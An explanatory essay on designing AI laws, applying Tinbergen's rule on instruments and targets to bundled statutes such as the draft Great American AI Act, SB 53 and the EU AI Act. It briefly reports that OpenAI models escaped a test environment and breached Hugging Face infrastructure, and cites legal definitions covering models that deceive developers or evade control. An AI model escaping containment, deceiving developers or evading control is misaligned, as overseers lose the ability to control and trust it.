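# Matching AI governance instruments to distinct targets

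## What it means for an AI law to have several targets

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) often pursue several aims at once. One example is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released for public comment on June 4, 2026. One part concerns the safety of the most capable AI models, and the rest concerns jobs, education, cybersecurity and research. The draft includes several existing bipartisan AI bills, as the law firm McGuireWoods noted in *The Great American AI Act* (2026). If Congress passed it, it would be an omnibus law, a single statute covering several subjects that Congress could have handled separately.

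The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte describes a draft law with a wide range of targets. Companies that train the most capable models and have more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, hire licensed auditors and report serious incidents to the government. Violations could cost them up to $1 million a day. The draft would also fund AI scholarships and set up centers for AI teaching at community colleges. Employers would have to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. Congress's auditors would review liquid cooling for data centers. For three years, the draft would also preempt, or displace, state laws on the development of AI models.

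Since about 1950, economists have studied how many policy tools a government needs for a given set of aims, and which tool should serve which aim. Political scientists have studied what happens to laws that combine many subjects. Both bodies of research are relevant to AI law, where the same statute or regulator may cover both rare disasters and everyday harms.

### Targets, instruments and enforcement

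A target is an outcome that lawmakers want a law to bring about, stated so that people can check whether it happened. An instrument is something a government can set independently to move a target. For example, a central bank may target 2% inflation and use the short-term interest rate as its instrument. A government may target unemployment below 5% and use spending on public works.

These terms come from the theory of economic policy, which the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen helped found. In *Problems of planning economic policy* (1998), a reprint of a 1959 essay, Tinbergen described policy design as a problem in which the aims are given and the means are unknown. The aims can be as broad as justice or freedom, but planners usually replace them with a short list of fixed targets, such as full employment and a stable price level, to make the problem solvable. More aims require a wider range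 of means. Under Tinbergen's rule, a government needs at least as many independent instruments as it has fixed, independent targets if it is to reach them all exactly.

AI laws fit the same scheme, though their targets are rarely so exact. The target of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is to prevent catastrophes, and one of its instruments is a requirement that large developers publish a safety framework. Colorado's AI Act, as enacted in May 2024, had the target of reducing discrimination by automated systems, and its instruments included a duty to assess a system's impact. Both examples come from *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Press coverage has called both statutes landmark AI legislation, although they have almost nothing in common. LawAI warns that the shared label may lead legislators to think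 one omnibus AI bill is enough, when they will probably need many.

Enforcement means getting people to obey a legal duty once it applies to them. LawAI breaks it into three questions: whether anyone can observe compliance, who will enforce, and whether the consequences of a breach are enough to deter. The answers can differ widely within a single law. Anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework, but it is much harder to see whether its engineers follow it. For that, an enforcer depends on audits, investigations and whistleblowers, which cost more and are less likely to catch a breach. The enforcer also needs legal authority, technical expertise and a budget. LawAI notes that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity. A fine of $1 million a day may therefore do little to deter a company that expects nobody to check.

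### Three kinds of bundling

People who call an AI law "bundled" may mean any of three things: one instrument serves several targets (bundling in an instrument), one statute contains many instruments with different targets (bundling in a statute), or one enforcement body has many duties (bundling in an enforcer).

An AI law may target several problems, each of which can occur without the others. For example, a state might worry about AI systems that help people make biological weapons and about hiring software that turns away older applicants.

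- The state passes a one-page act with a single duty. Every developer must pass an audit before releasing a system, and the auditor gives one combined grade for weapons risk and age bias. A new agency does nothing but check the certificates. The only bundling here is in the instrument.
- The state passes an act with two chapters. One requires a weapons audit, which a safety agency oversees. The other bans biased hiring software, and a civil rights agency handles complaints. The only bundling here is in the statute.
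- The state passes two acts several years apart, with one duty in each, and gives both to its attorney general. The only bundling here is in the enforcer.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* clearly bundles several targets into one statute. Its instruments are less bundled, since the audits deal only with catastrophic risk. Enforcement is only partly divided by target. The Labor Department would run most of the workforce programs and the National Science Foundation most of the education grants. But the House text would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small federal body that tests AI models, more than fifteen duties, including developing guidelines for detecting AI-generated content and examining safeguards against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. CAISI would also license the auditors and receive the incident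 reports, while federal and state attorneys general would bring cases to court.

A statute can contain many instruments without being bundled in this sense. In July 2026 the same sponsors introduced the frontier-safety part of their draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its instruments are published frameworks, audits and incident reports, which all serve the single target of preventing catastrophe.

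### Four targets that recur

Four targets recur in debates about AI law. To reduce catastrophic risk, a law might require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report dangerous incidents, as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do. To reduce discrimination, it might require companies to assess and manage bias in systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. To protect the environment, it might require data-center operators to disclose or limit their electricity and water use. To counter disinformation, it might require a disclaimer on AI-generated campaign material. By LawAI's count, over half of American states either require such a disclaimer or ban the material.

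Lawmakers often combine some of these targets with quite different aims. The Great American AI Act covers catastrophic risk at length. It touches on disinformation through its guidelines on synthetic content, and it barely addresses the environment, through research on energy efficiency and the review of liquid cooling. The sponsors' summary has no entry on discrimination by AI systems. Most of the rest of the draft covers workforce and research programs, which fall outside all four targets.

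Environmental damage also differs from the other targets in its source. LawAI left it out of its primer because the primer covers harms from using AI, whereas environmental damage comes largely from building and running it. A law that targets this damage may therefore have to reach different companies and facilities, and its enforcer may need different expertise.

### Where bundling could weaken enforcement

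A catastrophic-risk provision is a legal duty aimed at AI harms on the scale of mass casualties, very large damage or loss of human control. The Great American AI Act sets thresholds for the first two at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Whether bundling weakens the enforcement of such provisions is an open question. To answer it, researchers would need to compare a bundled duty with the same duty in its own statute or under its own enforcer. Nobody can observe both versions of one law in the same place at the same time, so the evidence has to come from cases that nearly match.

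A legal duty could be weakened at four points: legislators could water it down, vote it down or repeal it, or an enforcer could apply it weakly. Only the last is a matter of enforcement in the everyday sense, but the other three leave an enforcer with little or nothing to enforce.

Sponsors who need agreement on many subjects may give up a strict safety duty for something they want elsewhere in the text, or write a definition so broad that it covers every chapter but suits none of them well. They may also accept a stricter safety duty because they got what they wanted on another subject. Changes to a safety duty between drafts are weak evidence of such a trade unless a record ties them to another subject. The June draft called for audits of large developers twice a year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), while the stand-alone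 bill requires an annual compliance audit, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The stand-alone bill is milder on that point, but the sponsors spent seven weeks collecting comments between the two versions, and the frequency of audits might have fallen in a combined bill too.

When a bill has several targets, its popular parts can help the unpopular ones pass, or the unpopular parts can cause the whole bill to fail. The first reactions to the draft Great American AI Act show how either could happen, because groups liked some parts and opposed others. NetChoice, a technology industry group, liked the education and workforce provisions but objected to what it called an "aggressive auditing regime", Roll Call reported. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the attention to catastrophic risk but opposed the preemption of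 state laws.

Statements like these are weak evidence because lobbyists often ask for more than they expect to get. Votes are better evidence, especially when legislators remove one chapter and the count changes. What happened to the same provision in a separate bill is also useful evidence, though separate bills fail too. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

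After a law passes, legislators can delay, amend or repeal it, and courts can block it. When one statute covers several targets, a campaign against one chapter may reopen all of them, but supporters of the other chapters may also defend the whole statute. The European Commission announced plans to revise the EU's AI Act, a broad statute, before it was fully in force. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser describe the episode in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, and mention reports of heavy American pressure to loosen the rules on large AI companies.

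Narrow laws run into this kind of trouble too, so breadth cannot be the whole explanation. Colorado postponed its discrimination law until at least June 2026, and federal courts blocked election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii on free-speech grounds. Evidence that breadth contributes would be a case where objections to one target led to cuts in the provisions for another, or a pattern of safety duties lasting longer in narrow statutes than in broad ones. It would also matter what each amendment did, because a revised safety duty may be better than the original. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser argue that lawmakers should expect to revise AI rules as they learn more.

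An agency enforcing a law with several targets has to choose which duties to neglect if it has too few staff. It may put off preventing rare disasters before it puts off complaints from job applicants, because neglecting disaster prevention is more likely to go unnoticed for years. But a larger agency may find it easier to hire scarce technical experts, and what it learns in one kind of case can help in another. The Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, but the summary of the draft does not divide that sum among the center's many duties.

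Bundling duties in one enforcer matters most here, however many statutes create them. The useful evidence is staff and money per duty, the number of audits read and investigations opened, and the time between an incident report and a response. A before-and-after comparison would be especially informative if an agency took on a new duty while its budget stayed the same. A low number of penalties, on its own, could mean either that companies comply or that nobody is checking. The record is still short for catastrophic-risk provisions in American AI law, because California's governor signed SB 53 only in September 2025 and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December.

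## Stating the targets and checking that they are distinct

Before lawmakers can count or assign policy instruments, they have to state each target specifically enough to tell whether it has been missed. One such target is "no single incident before 2035 in which an AI model contributes to more than 50 deaths," which specifies an event to count, a threshold, a period and a causal link to AI. Two people who disagree about the merits of the law could look at the same facts and agree on whether it had reached that target. "Make AI safe" is too vague, because its supporters could call almost any year a success.

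Statutes rarely contain such a sentence. Their definitions come closest, since a definition fixes which harms the duties are about.

### How existing laws word their targets

California's SB 53 has the most exact wording of the laws compared here. The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in an online archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes, with the same thresholds as the draft Great American AI Act: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property worth over $1 billion damaged or lost. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model did at least one of the following:

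- gave expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Small choices in this wording matter. Ten separate incidents with 40 deaths each would all fall below the first threshold. A stock market crash would not count toward the second, because the bill excluded losses in share value, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). A previous analysis by the same committee shows that an earlier draft set the first threshold at 100 people.

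The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, uses a much looser term, "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines it as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through negative effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition contains no number. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever a company releases a better one.

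The term is broad. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, in the Act's preamble, lists help with weapons, loss of control, offensive hacking and self-replicating models, but also discriminatory bias and disinformation. Three of the four recurring targets in AI law therefore fall under one phrase, and only environmental damage has no clear place in the list. This breadth lets an enforcer respond to a danger that nobody foresaw in 2024, but it also makes it hard to tell whether the enforcer has succeeded.

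The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), by contrast, defined algorithmic discrimination as any condition in which the use of an AI system "results in an unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of their age, race, disability, sex or another protected trait. It set no minimum number of victims, so one rejected applicant could be enough. An earlier version, the Colorado General Assembly's *SB24-205* (2024), covered any system that "materially increases the risk of" such treatment. The enacted wording is easier to check because an investigator can look for a result instead of estimating a probability.

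Colorado's AI Act still left open how to measure unfairness. Researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them mutually exclusive, LawAI notes. Suppose that 30 of 100 older applicants and 60 of 100 younger ones are qualified for a job. Software that picks exactly the qualified people makes no mistakes, but it selects younger applicants at twice the rate. To equalize the rates by picking 45 from each group, it would have to accept at least 15 unqualified older applicants and reject at least 15 qualified younger ones. The act's use of the word "unlawful" left the choice of measure to existing discrimination law. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, alleging that it failed to define algorithmic discrimination adequately, according to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*. In May 2026 Colorado replaced the act with a law that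 drops the term "algorithmic discrimination", CFO Dive reported.

Measurable targets for energy and disinformation are harder to find in AI laws. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how much energy a model uses, but it sets no limit. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 is not an AI law, but it includes a measurable target. As enacted, it required operators of data centers opening from July 2026 to bring their power usage effectiveness down to 1.2. This is the total energy a site consumes divided by the energy that reaches its computers, so an inspector can check it with two meters.

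For disinformation, the EU has set a duty that inspectors can check but has not stated an outcome. Since August 2026, companies have had to clearly label AI-generated or altered images, video and audio (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). Inspectors can count missing labels, but the count doesn't measure whether fewer people believe false things. To make that the target, lawmakers would first have to agree on what "false" means.

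### Why a catastrophe target needs a second measure

Even an exact target gives slow feedback if the event is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year without a law and 0.5% a year with it. Ten years would pass without a catastrophe about 90% of the time without the law (0.99^10) and about 95% of the time with it (0.995^10). A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the law worked. Lawmakers need to count something more frequent, and both California and the EU chose incidents.

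The definitions of an incident in reporting rules have proved awkward to apply. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI Act's "serious incident" covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that only harm to property plausibly fits the Hugging Face case, and that "property" here appears to mean physical objects. The Commission's non-binding guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI did report the breach to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

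SB 53 fits the case no better. LawAI points out that three of SB 53's four categories of "critical safety incident" require harm to have occurred already. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which a developer cannot judge with confidence. The high bar was partly deliberate. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators responded to opposition in part by narrowing some categories to incidents that result in harm.

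LawAI recommends that California define incidents by observable events, such as a model circumventing its developer's controls or carrying out an autonomous cyberattack, whether or not anyone is hurt. This would give the state more incidents to count, but a rise in reports could mean either worse models or better monitoring, because a company that looks harder for incidents will find more of them.

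### A test for distinctness

Two targets are distinct if a law could fully meet either one while missing the other. The targets "no deaths from AI" and "no AI incident with more than 50 deaths" are not distinct, because the second is part of the first. A law could meet the second and miss the first, but any law that met the first would also meet the second.

Most pairs among the four recurring targets easily pass the test for distinctness. California could go ten years without a catastrophe while hiring software turned away older applicants every day. It could also eliminate biased hiring software and still suffer an attack with a virus that a model helped to design. A data center can stay within its energy limit while training a dangerous model, or exceed it while running a harmless one. Two targets can be distinct even if they tend to be met or missed together, because the test is only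 whether one can be met while the other is missed.

AI-run persuasion is harder to classify. It looks like disinformation, but the EU also treats it as a danger of the most capable models, whose developers must address "harmful manipulation", Xinhua reported. Whether there are one or two targets depends on the wording. Labeling all synthetic media and preventing models from manipulating people on a large scale are distinct targets, because either can be met while the other is missed. A chatbot could announce that it is an AI and then persuade thousands of voters with misleading arguments, while a prankster could post one unlabeled fake video that hardly anyone sees. But if lawmakers write the first target as "AI does not mislead voters", it already covers much of the second.

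SB 53 avoids most of this overlap by leaving out persuasion. If a model swayed an election, the incident would not meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk unless it also involved one of the listed acts and crossed a threshold for casualties or damage.

Another hard case is a biased failure in critical infrastructure. Software managing a power grid during a heat wave might repeatedly cut off districts where most residents belong to an ethnic minority, killing 60 people. This would be both a disaster and a case of discrimination, so it would count against both targets. The targets are still distinct, because the same software could have cut off every district equally, or could have overcharged the minority districts without endangering anyone.

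This event could qualify as a serious incident under EU law on several grounds. Under California law, it might not count as a catastrophic risk, despite the 60 deaths, because a faulty decision about power cuts is not clearly a cyberattack, a crime or an escape from human control.

### The argument that the harms are connected

Some scholars object to separating everyday harms from catastrophic ones, most directly the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). Most people who discuss existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse, assume it would come from what Kasirzadeh calls a decisive event, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable system. The paper describes an alternative, accumulative path, in which manipulation, surveillance, insecure networks and economic disruption gradually weaken a society's institutions until a shock that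 a healthier society would have survived causes irreversible collapse.

If Kasirzadeh is right, the single-incident rule in SB 53 does not cover one route to catastrophe. The result of the distinctness test also changes over a long period. A state could miss its targets on disinformation and discrimination for one year and still avoid disaster, but it might not avoid disaster if it missed them for thirty years.

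Under the accumulative hypothesis, reducing everyday harms may be necessary to prevent catastrophe in the long run, but it is not sufficient. Perfect control of bias and disinformation would not stop someone from using a model to build a biological weapon. The hypothesis rests on a scenario and an analysis of how social systems interact, not on measurements of how much a given amount of bias or manipulation raises the chance of collapse. Lawmakers have good reason to take it seriously but cannot yet use it to set a threshold.

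Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher focus more on the dispute between the two camps. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), they separate the evaluation of particular risks from the politics of risk, and warn that neither set of risks may get proper attention if the camps cannot hold a productive discussion. In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas had already proposed a way to cooperate, based on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people who disagree about fundamental reasons can still agree on a particular policy. For example, someone worried about biased lending and someone worried about biological weapons might both want the government to have the power to inspect AI models.

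These two papers support working together, but neither requires the targets to be the same. Stix and Maas expect each camp to keep its own perspective. Two targets can share a supporter, an instrument or a cause and still need separate checks on whether the law has achieved each one.

Another reply to the argument from connection is that problems with the same cause do not necessarily have the same remedy. The same general-purpose model may invent a court case for a lawyer, encourage a teenager to self-harm and help a hacker, but a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) compares such models to knives, for which the rules depend on the use. Airports ban knives from cabins, hospitals count surgical instruments after an operation, and criminal law punishes stabbings. Coglianese and Crum conclude that the governance of AI "cannot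 take a single form nor emanate from a single law or lawmaker".

The reply has limits, because some remedies may address several harms at once. Coglianese and Crum also recommend management-based regulation, which requires companies to find and manage their own risks, and such a duty could cover many harms. Better security for a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could protect against both terrorists and fraudsters. Each remedy therefore has to be checked separately to see whether it can serve connected harms.

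### Britain's change of remit

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced AI models. The institute's early plans covered misuse of the models, loss of control, and harms to society such as bias and misinformation. On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

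Kyle said the institute's work would not change, but critics were unconvinced. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, was deeply concerned about the explicit exclusion of bias and warned that a narrower approach could leave many harms unaddressed. Discrimination remained illegal under the Equality Act, but the state's best-known team of AI testers would no longer focus on it.

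The institute has since done much work on catastrophic risk. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control. That December, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* stated that its testers had bypassed the safeguards of every system they tested.

The institute still studied social questions. The same report covered people's use of AI for emotional support. Researchers from the institute also worked on *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), in which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make its claims less accurate. The institute kept studying persuasion even though the government had ruled out a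 focus on freedom of speech, which suggests that security and disinformation are hard to separate in practice.

The episode is limited evidence on bundling. The institute tests models but cannot fine companies, so it is not fully an enforcer. Growing public concern and more capable models could also explain its output after February 2025.

### Signs of a badly stated target

The opening article of the EU AI Act, as archived by AGORA, lists promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among the Act's purposes. The same sentence mentions health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law, environmental protection and innovation. It does not specify how to measure trustworthiness or which aim should prevail when two conflict. A company, a civil rights group and a safety researcher could all support trustworthy AI while wanting different things from the enforcer.

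Purpose clauses are often vague, and the Act's later articles contain much more specific duties. Tomić and Štimac (2025), in *Pinning Down an Octopus*, attribute some of the abstraction in EU law to the need for agreement among countries with different interests. They distinguish a conceptual definition, which marks out what a regulator has authority over, from an operational one, which breaks a problem into parts that a regulator can act on. They think the AI Act relies too heavily on conceptual definitions. Citing earlier research on public policy, they write that policies fail more often because the problem was poorly defined than because the goals or instruments were wrong.

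One way to test a target is to ask what evidence would make the law's supporters admit that the law had missed it. If they cannot name any, the target needs rewriting. It is also a bad sign if the target describes an instrument. Colorado's 2026 law requires companies to notify people when automated technology helps make an important decision about them, and gives people a right to human review after a bad outcome, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). If the target were "every affected person receives a notice", Colorado could meet it without making any decision fairer.

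## Counting the instruments: Tinbergen's rule

Once lawmakers have a list of distinct targets, they can check whether they have enough instruments to reach them. Jan Tinbergen worked out the test in 1952 using cases from economics. In one, a government uses public spending and the exchange rate to reach a chosen level of production and a chosen balance of payments. The argument doesn't depend on the subject, so it also applies to audits and safety tests.

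### How the rule follows from the equations

An economic forecaster usually takes a government's policies as given and calculates what will happen to jobs or prices. Tinbergen (1952), in *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, reversed the problem by starting from the desired results and solving for the policies.

The simplest version is a single equation:

y = Ax

Here y is the list of targets, measured as improvements over what would happen without the law, and x is the list of instrument settings, such as the number of audits a year. A is a table of effects, with one row for each target and one column for each instrument. Each number is how far one more unit of an instrument moves a target.

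With two targets, every possible result is a point on a graph, with progress on one target on the horizontal axis and progress on the other on the vertical axis. A single instrument always moves the two targets in the same proportion, so a government that has only this instrument can reach only the points on one straight line. A second instrument that moves the targets in a different proportion lets the government reach any point on the graph. With three targets, the graph has three dimensions, and the government needs a third instrument because two can reach only the points on one plane.

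If every number in the fairness row of A is a quarter of the number above it in the safety row, fairness will improve by a quarter as much as safety, whatever the settings. Rows are independent if none is a weighted sum of the others. A government can hit any set of fixed targets exactly only if A has as many independent rows as there are targets. A has one column for each instrument, and a table can't have more independent rows than columns, so the government needs at least as many instruments as targets.

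Economists call the requirement of having at least as many instruments as targets the order condition, and the requirement that the instruments be independent the rank condition. Don (2004) explains in *How econometric models help policy makers* that the order condition is necessary but not sufficient, and that a government with too few instruments can still reach some combinations of targets. One instrument can hit two targets if a single setting happens to achieve both, but lawmakers who choose their targets first have no reason to expect this.

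Tinbergen called a policy inconsistent if no settings could reach its targets. If many settings could reach them, he called the policy indeterminate, and the government had to specify its targets more exactly.

### Two duties and two targets

Suppose a state wants to improve safety from catastrophic harm by 9 points and fairness by 5 (all the numbers here are invented). It has two instruments. One requires developers to evaluate their models for dangerous abilities before release. The other requires deployers, the companies that use the models, to audit their systems for bias.

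| Effect of one unit | Developer evaluation duty | Deployer audit duty |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic safety | 4 | 1 |
| Fairness | 1 | 3 |

Each duty helps a little with the other target. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities may notice biased answers, and an auditor looking for bias may notice a security hole. If e is the setting of the evaluation duty and a is the setting of the audit duty, the state has to solve two equations:

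- Safety: 4e + a = 9
- Fairness: e + 3a = 5

The only solution is e = 2 and a = 1. Two units of evaluation and one of audits bring safety to 8 + 1 = 9 and fairness to 2 + 3 = 5.

If the state drops the audit duty, no setting of the evaluation duty meets both targets. To reach 9 on safety, the state has to set the evaluation duty at 2.25, which leaves fairness at 2.25, less than half of its target. To reach 5 on fairness, it has to set the duty at 5, which raises safety to 20.

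The state could compromise. A common method, least squares, picks the setting that minimizes the sum of the two squared misses, which here is 41/17, or about 2.41. Safety ends up at 9.65, slightly above its target of 9, and fairness at 2.41. The compromise hardly helps fairness, because the evaluation duty moves safety four times as much as fairness, and raising fairness soon pushes safety far past its target.

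### When two instruments count as one

Suppose the state replaces the audit duty with one that moves safety by 2 and fairness by 0.5 per unit, such as a requirement that developers hire outsiders to repeat the same evaluations. The state still has two instruments, but the equations are now 4e + 2a = 9 and e + 0.5a = 5. Dividing the first by four gives e + 0.5a = 2.25, which contradicts the second. One unit of the new duty has the same effect as half a unit of the evaluation duty, so the two count as one instrument for these targets, and every combination of settings moves fairness a quarter as much as safety.

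Whether two instruments are independent depends on the list of targets. Tobin (1990), in *On the theory of macroeconomic policy*, argued that fiscal and monetary policy, the two standard tools for managing demand, can't together deliver both full employment and stable prices because they move jobs and prices in the same proportion, apart from small and temporary effects through exchange rates. Tobin added that the mix of the two tools does have important effects on how a country divides its output between investment and consumption. Similarly, two AI evaluation duties might be interchangeable for safety and fairness but use different amounts of electricity, so they would count as two instruments if the state added an energy target.

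A government must also control an instrument to count it. Don gives the example of Dutch wages, which economists could not treat as a government instrument unless the government declared that it would change the law and take control of them. Similarly, an American state can't count federal controls on chip exports toward its own targets.

### What loosens the rule

Tinbergen's rule applies when a government wants to hit its targets exactly and can set its instruments at any level, but laws rarely meet either condition.

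Henri Theil dropped Tinbergen's fixed targets. In Theil's method, a government gives each target a weight and chooses the instrument settings that minimize the weighted sum of the misses. It can also count heavy use of an instrument as a loss. Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett (2011) point out in *The theory of economic policy* that this method gives an answer even when there are fewer instruments than targets. But that answer is only the least bad setting, and it may still miss the targets by a wide margin.

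The weights determine which target the compromise favors. The least-squares setting of 2.41 gave safety and fairness equal weight. If the state gives fairness ten times the weight of safety, the best setting of the evaluation duty rises to about 3.31, and fairness rises to the same level. If it gives safety ten times the weight of fairness, the best setting falls to about 2.27 and fairness falls with it. A statute with too few instruments and no stated priorities leaves the choice of weights to whoever enforces it.

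The rule loosens further when targets are minimums. "At least 9" is a more natural target for safety than "exactly 9", because legislators wouldn't object to extra safety. With both targets as minimums, the evaluation duty alone is enough, since a setting of 5 brings fairness to 5 and safety to 20. But if each unit of either duty costs companies the same, using both duties lowers the total cost from 5 to 3.

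One instrument can meet the minimums for several targets only if it moves every target in the right direction. A duty to publish details of tests for dangerous abilities might improve outside scrutiny but also give attackers useful hints. Making the duty stricter would then help one target and hurt another, and the state would need a second instrument to undo the damage.

Limits on the settings make the problem harder. If the state can't raise the evaluation duty above 3, perhaps because there are too few qualified evaluators, the duty alone can't bring fairness above 3. Limits can also keep a government from reaching its targets when it has enough instruments to satisfy Tinbergen's rule but their effects are nearly the same. Suppose the repeat evaluations move fairness by 0.6 per unit instead of 0.5. The two duties are now independent, so the equations have an exact solution, but it requires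 27.5 units of repeat evaluations and minus 11.5 units of the original duty. The state can't apply this solution because it can't require a negative number of evaluations.

Politics also limits which instruments a government can use. While negotiating a coalition after the Dutch election of January 2003, the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats asked the planning bureau to estimate the effects of their proposed programs. They wanted a balanced budget by 2007, even on cautious assumptions, without harming growth or employment. They had also ruled out some instruments and set conditions on the distribution of income. Some of the less harmful ways to raise taxes, especially on owner-occupied homes, were politically taboo. Don recounts that this combination proved impossible, and the talks collapsed almost three months after the election.

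Finally, the numbers in A can change when people react to a law. The American economist Robert Lucas made this objection to Tinbergen's approach in 1976. If a safety duty starts at 10^26 computing operations, a developer may train its next model just below that level, and tightening the duty will then achieve less than the old figures suggest. Acocella and colleagues reply that private actors usually can't cancel a policy completely and often wouldn't want to. They model policy as a game in which several players have instruments. If two players can each control the same outcome but want different values for it, no settings can satisfy both. A state and a federal government that disagree about how strict AI audits should be could end up in this position, however many instruments each has. Tinbergen called the single policymaker a useful fiction, because a central government is made up of many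 people who don't always act together.

### The objection that real policies are portfolios

Researchers have used the rule outside economic policy. William Knudson applied it to energy and climate policy in *The Environment, Energy, and the Tinbergen Rule* (2009). Rising energy prices and concern about global warming had produced many policy goals, and Knudson warned that governments with fewer tools than targets would miss some of the targets. He also noted that some tools help with several targets, while others help with one and make another harder to reach. A subsidy for domestic coal, for example, might reduce a country's dependence on imported fuel but raise its emissions.

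del Rio and Howlett (2013), in *Beyond the “Tinbergen Rule” in Policy Design*, think the rule has little use except in the simplest cases. Governments usually work with portfolios of tools, and many portfolios grew by accident as legislators piled new tools and aims on top of old ones. Del Río and Howlett sort these portfolios by whether they involve several goals, several policy areas and several levels of government, which gives eight types. They expect the types with a single goal to be rare. As a portfolio spreads across more policy areas and governments, technical calculation matters less and political bargaining matters more.

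Much of this criticism applies to a stricter maxim than the one Tinbergen derived. Del Río and Howlett describe the rule as a recommendation of one tool per goal, but in the equation y = Ax, every instrument may affect every target, and the rule sets only a minimum number of instruments. They also quote Tinbergen as writing that complicated systems of economic policy "will almost invariably be a mixture of instruments". They cite Knudson's article when they complain of attempts to force complex situations into a simple mold, although Knudson allowed for tools with several effects.

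Del Río and Howlett's point about interactions is a more serious objection. The equation adds up the instruments' effects as if each worked the same way whether or not the others were present. They distinguish four possibilities for two tools that would each achieve 1 on their own. A combined effect below 1 is a strong conflict, one between 1 and 2 is a weak conflict, one of exactly 2 means the effects simply add up, and one above 2 is synergy.

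Tools in AI law could plausibly strengthen or weaken one another. Protection for whistleblowers could make audits more effective, because employees could tell auditors where to look. A rule that shields audited companies from lawsuits could weaken liability's deterrent effect. Lawmakers who combined such tools would have to estimate the effect of the whole package, because separate estimates for each tool would mislead them. They would still need tools that can move the targets in different proportions.

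A long list of tools is no sign of an effective policy either. Migone and Howlett (2024), in *The purpose of policy portfolios*, criticize researchers who compare policies by the number of tools in them. Their example is the abortion bans that many American states adopted after the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade in 2022, which were quite simple but had major effects. An article in *IMF Staff papers* (1968) argued that a country's political and administrative machinery can coordinate only so many policies, so each new instrument strains that machinery more as the number already in use grows. Tobin, however, advised policymakers to diversify their instruments when they are uncertain of the effects, which is a reason to have more than the minimum.

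### The rule limits instruments, not statutes

Nothing in y = Ax represents a statute. Whether a legislature passes the evaluation duty and the audit duty in one bill or two, the table of effects is the same and the solution is still 2 and 1, provided that the duties and their enforcement don't change. An omnibus law with enough independent instruments satisfies Tinbergen's rule, and the rule alone gives a legislature no reason to split it.

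Even a short, narrow law can fail by having fewer instruments than targets. The one-page act with a combined audit grade for weapons risk and age bias has one instrument for two targets. The state can raise or lower the pass mark, but it can't require more protection against weapons risk without also changing what it requires on bias. A developer might even pass with a dangerous model by scoring very well on age bias. The state could fix this by setting a separate pass mark for each risk, which would give the same one-page act two instruments, as long as companies could improve on one risk without improving equally on the other.

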